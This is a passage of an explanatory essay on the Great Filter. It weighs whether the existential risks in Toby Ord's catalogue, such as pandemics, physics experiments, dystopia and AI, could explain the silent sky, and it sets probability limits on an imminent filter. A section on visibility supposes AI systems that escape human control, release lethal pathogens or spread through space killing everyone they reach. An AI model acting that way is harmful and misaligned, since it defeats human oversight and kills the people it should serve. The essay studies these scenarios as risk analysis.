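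That example implies a risk of nearly 10% per century, about three times Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. More importantly, the risk must continue for tens of thousands of years while nobody leaves or finds a defence. A civilisation that needed 1,000 years to launch self-copying probes would have a 37% chance of surviving that long. Biotechnology could therefore be the filter only if it were much deadlier than in the example or if settling other stars took a very long time.

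Physics experiments do well on the first test because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so every civilisation might eventually try the same fatal experiment. If it destroyed the whole planet, no later species could try again. An experiment that destroyed space itself, with the destruction spreading at nearly the speed of light, would be a poor candidate for the filter, since some earlier civilisation would probably have destroyed our part of the universe already. Known experiments also look safe, because similar collisions happen in nature all the time.

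To be the filter, a permanent dystopia would have to stop all colonists for billions of years, in nearly every civilisation. A regime might want to stop them because distant colonies would be hard to control. But one regime that allowed expansion, or one successful revolt, could be enough for a civilisation to fill its galaxy. The other risks in Ord's row are weaker candidates. Microbes from another planet would threaten only some civilisations, and hostile aliens would need to have spread without our noticing.

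Hanson made a similar selection from Bostrom's list in his 2010 post, mainly by asking what would be visible. He ruled out hostile AI, descendants whose values had drifted from ours, and fast-spreading "grey goo" (self-copying machines that consume everything around them). That left slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian regime that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens. He thought each was unlikely and doubted that such events would destroy all advanced life on Earth.

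### Would a hostile AI be visible?

AI, the largest risk in Ord's table, is also the most disputed candidate for a filter still ahead. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys civilisations before they can settle other planets. He argues that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. He expects other civilisations to develop the two technologies in the same order.

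A civilisation confined to one planet would have nowhere to escape to. Automated weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent system might release a lethal virus because it judged living things to be a waste of energy and space. Garrett suggests that a civilisation typically lasts 100–200 years after it begins to communicate by radio. On optimistic assumptions about life, one such civilisation arises in our galaxy every century, so only one or two exist at any one time and we are unlikely to detect them.

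This could explain why astronomers have heard no radio signals, but the lack of colonisation is harder to explain. If one civilisation arose every century for ten billion years, our galaxy would have produced 100 million of them, and a single one that expanded could have filled it. Garrett acknowledges that machines would be especially well suited to interstellar travel, so his proposal requires the machines to die with their makers, or at least never to spread, in practically every case. A nuclear war might destroy both, but it is hard to see why a system clever enough to take over a planet would almost always die with the civilisation that built it.

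Katja Grace argues the opposite in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI escaped human control and reshaped the reachable universe, our star system would have passed the entire Great Filter, even though humanity had lost everything. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* similarly argues that if hostile AIs had ended many other civilisations, we should see those AIs spreading, or they should already have destroyed us.

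The second possibility is compatible with an empty sky if such AIs spread at nearly the speed of light and kill everyone they reach, because observers can then exist only where none has arrived yet. A contribution to *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* makes this point and concludes that humanity may be the first civilisation, or close to it. Even so, AI would not be the filter. If many civilisations had reached our stage long ago and each had produced such a system, at least one of those systems would probably have reached Earth before humans evolved, so something else must have made civilisations like ours rare.

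Machines might also have no wish to spread. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* reports a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov that rational AI might see little point in expansion if the usual motives for it are prestige and romance. The paper disagrees, because probes would offer protection against a local disaster and take few resources to send. Sending a 10 kg probe at 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, a trivial amount for a civilisation with industry in space. The paper expects the probes to be hard to notice, which weakens the argument that we would see a hostile AI. But it also argues that a single old civilisation of this kind should have left traces near the Sun, so quiet expansion does not make AI the filter either.

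Some AI catastrophes would leave nothing behind to spread through space. For example, a pathogen that a terrorist made with AI could be part of a late filter for the same reasons as any other engineered pathogen. But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord does not say whether his 10% estimate includes such cases.

Failing the visibility test does not make AI safe. If the filter is early, humanity may be the first civilisation in its part of the universe to build advanced AI, and the silence is not evidence of whether humans or machines will control what happens next. Confidence in a late filter does lower the risk of a visibly expanding AI, because it makes every kind of expansion unlikely. If the chance of such an AI is 10% without a late filter, it falls to 7.5% for someone who gives a late filter a 25% chance, and to 0.6% for someone who gives it a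 94% chance, the figure that the self-indication assumption produced in the earlier example.

### Comparing sizes

The filter in the earlier example let through one planet in 10²⁰, a reduction of 20 orders of magnitude. If a fraction s of civilisations survives a threat, the threat accounts for −log₁₀(s) of those orders of magnitude.

| Share of civilisations that survive | Orders of magnitude supplied | Share of the whole filter |
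|---|---|---|
| 5 in 6 | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 30% |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 20 | 100% |

If every civilisation had Ord's 5 in 6 chance of surviving its most dangerous century, all the risks in his catalogue together would account for less than a hundredth of the filter. A 1 in 2 chance of survival would account for little more. Hanson observes that even a disaster that only one world in a million avoids would leave most of the filter unexplained.

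Repeating the risk every century strengthens the filter, but slowly. At 1 in 6 per century, a civilisation's chance of survival would take about 25,000 years to fall to 1 in 10²⁰, and no civilisation could spread beyond its home during that time.

Ord's figure of 1 in 6 is a degree of belief about one civilisation, and it may combine very different possibilities. These comparisons therefore don't establish that a catalogue like his has almost nothing to do with the Great Filter, as they would if 1 in 6 were the share of civilisations that fail.

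Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that a new drug kills everybody who takes it, and that it is otherwise harmless. If 20 patients take it, each has a 1 in 6 chance of dying, and the chance that all 20 die is also 1 in 6. If the patients' risks were independent, each would still have a 1 in 6 chance of dying, but the chance that all 20 died would be about 1 in 3.7 million billion.

In the same way, Ord's 1 in 6 could mean that about a sixth of civilisations fail at our stage. It could also combine some chance that nearly all of them fail, because they all discover the same fatal technology, with a larger chance that very few do.

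### A limit on belief in an imminent filter

The total does, however, limit how likely an imminent filter can be. If a filter would stop almost every civilisation within the coming century of its history, humanity would almost certainly be among the victims. So

credence in the filter × share of civilisations it stops ≤ total risk this century

A near-certain filter stops almost all civilisations, so the credence that it is still ahead can barely exceed the total risk. If the filter stops only nine civilisations in ten, the limit is about 1.11 times the total risk.

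Someone who accepts Ord's table can therefore give at most a 17% chance to a near-certain filter that causes an existential catastrophe this century. If they regard the whole AI row as visible and remove it, the limit falls to about 9%. The limit is only about 1% using the superforecasters' median of 1%, and 6% using the tournament experts' median. Both medians are for extinction by 2100, so these two limits do not cover a filter that leaves people alive under a permanent dictatorship.

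The limits don't cover filters that act in a later century or that involve no catastrophe. Interstellar travel might simply be impossible, which would keep humanity in the solar system. In the earlier example, the chance of a late filter, given the silence, was 25%. Someone who accepts both that figure and the 9% limit must assign at least 16 of the 25 percentage points to filters that act later or less violently.

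Low estimates of extinction risk are harder to reconcile with a late filter if humanity is close to spreading to other stars. Hanson thought small self-copying probes might be possible within a few centuries. If so, a late filter would have to act before then or very soon after the first launches. Spreading the 25% evenly over four centuries gives about 6% for this century. That is compatible with Ord's catalogue and just compatible with the experts' median, but it is six times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes. Anyone who accepts both the superforecasters' figure and a short wait for interstellar probes should think the filter is probably early, or that something other than extinction stops civilisations from spreading.

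### Raising the figures in the catalogue

The same inequality works in reverse, so someone convinced that a deadly filter lies just ahead has to raise their estimate of the total risk to at least their level of confidence in that filter. In a 1996 mailing-list message titled *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson wrote that if the whole filter lay ahead, people should become "obsessively focused" on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios. He pointed to Leslie's *The End of the World* for a list. Two years later he wrote that if the filter lay ahead, the silence would mean that at least one scenario on such a list was much more probable than it looked.

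Most of the increase should go to threats that were already likely and that could also stop nearly every other civilization. The example below starts from Ord's figures and a guess at how much of each row consists of near-certain filters. It then raises the total chance of such a filter this century from 1.7% to 50%. For simplicity, it counts only the threat that strikes first.

| Entry | Ord's figure | Share of it from near-certain filters (invented) | New figure |
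|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen threats | 3.3% | 30% | 30% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 10% | 11% |
| AI | 10% | 2% | 11% |
| Other human-made risks | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 1% | 0.08% |

Unforeseen threats overtake AI because a filter could easily be a technology nobody has imagined. The figure for AI hardly changes, since most of its row covers systems that would spread visibly. Nuclear war and climate change fall slightly because another threat is more likely to come first. Different guesses in the third column would change the order, but only a very different view of nuclear war would bring it near the top.

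A larger entry for unforeseen threats is hard to test. Hanson warned against explaining the whole filter by whatever people understand least, whether that is a past step or a future one. In 2010 he also noted that a late filter conflicts with ordinary evidence, because past wars and pandemics suggest that such events could kill half of humanity but probably not everybody. Anyone who believes in a late filter has to explain what could go so much more wrong in the future than the smaller disasters of the past.

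Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, found that three popular ways of reasoning from one's own existence imply a higher extinction risk than people would otherwise expect, though one of them gives different results on some assumptions. At most one of the three can be right. Hanson raised his estimate of existential risk drastically because of this result, but he still thought almost all of the filter was probably in the past, perhaps at the origin of life.

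Low risk estimates in a catalogue can also be evidence against a filter close ahead, if they are based on something better than intuition. The estimates for natural hazards are, but there is no evidence either way about unforeseen technologies, which are the most likely source of a late filter. A catalogue can therefore rule out some candidates quite firmly, but it provides little evidence about whether any filter lies ahead.

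### Urgent or hopeless?

Hanson thinks that the more of the filter is still ahead, the more careful humanity should be to avoid disasters. He recommends refuges, which could help against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change because none of these involves hunting for survivors. They would not help much against a worldwide totalitarian regime.

Bostrom argues in his 2008 essay that if the filter is ahead, humanity must "relinquish all hope" of colonising the galaxy, because it has no reason to expect better luck than almost every other species at our stage had. He does not say that precautions are pointless. A filter that allows humanity another 10,000 years is much better for the people who would live during that time than one that allows only ten years.

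Carl Shulman turned the bleak reading into an argument in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). He compares a plan to escape a late filter to the old story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to find him. Shulman argues that if almost no civilisation escapes, almost none has adopted a plan that works, so humanity's adoption of a plan is strong evidence that the plan will fail. To expect success, people would need to be very confident that their plan was both good and highly unusual.

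The strength of the argument depends on how many civilisations have tried. Suppose a million reached our stage and one in ten built refuges. If refuges gave each a 1% chance of filling its surroundings, we should expect about 1,000 expanding civilisations. Seeing none would mean that refuges almost never work. If only 100 had reached our stage and ten had built refuges, we should expect just one expanding civilisation even with a 10% chance of success, so seeing none would not be surprising. If the filter is early and humanity is alone, nobody else has tried anything and the argument does not apply.

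Garrett recommends strict worldwide regulation of AI and faster settlement of other planets. Both may be sensible, but if his theory is right, millions of civilisations in our galaxy probably had the same ideas and still died out.

*"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests choosing a strategy at random, because that would be less likely to repeat what other civilisations did. The post acknowledges a problem if every civilisation does this, since with enough of them, some would try each of the good strategies, and one success could be enough to fill the sky with signs of life. Random choices also include many bad plans, and following one would be a large sacrifice if no late filter existed.

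*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* makes a different argument, that a universe with a late filter is better than one with an early filter because it contains more life. Similarly, if humanity had to face a 50% chance of extinction, it would be better to face it in five years than in a minute. One commenter replied that this may be true from a God's-eye view, but we already know that humanity has passed the early steps, so learning that the filter is still ahead is discouraging.

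The post also defends spending on late filters by asking people to choose a policy for everyone in their position across all possible universes. Suppose the filter is late, 10²⁰ civilisations reach our stage, and each has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of spreading. A policy that doubled each civilisation's chance would raise the expected number of successes from one to two, but it would add only 1 in 10²⁰ to any single civilisation's chance. Whether this gives humanity a reason to act depends on a disputed view of how to make decisions.

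Someone who considers only humanity's own prospects should put most weight on the cases where effort can change the outcome. Halving Ord's 1 in 6 risk would raise the chance of survival by about eight percentage points, while doubling a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of survival would add almost nothing. A person who gives a near-certain filter a 25% chance and otherwise accepts Ord's estimates should value ordinary precautions at about three-quarters of their value without the filter. Their priorities among the known threats would hardly change, because the cases that matter most are still those in which precautions work.

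Urgency does make sense if the filter is only partial, at least for plans that few other civilisations are likely to have tried. If humanity had only a 1% chance of getting through, as in Hanson's illustration, a plan that raised this to 10% would add nine percentage points, slightly more than halving Ord's total risk would. If nearly every civilisation that built refuges still failed, more refuges would be a poor choice, and it might be worth funding a more unusual plan, even if it seemed less likely to succeed.
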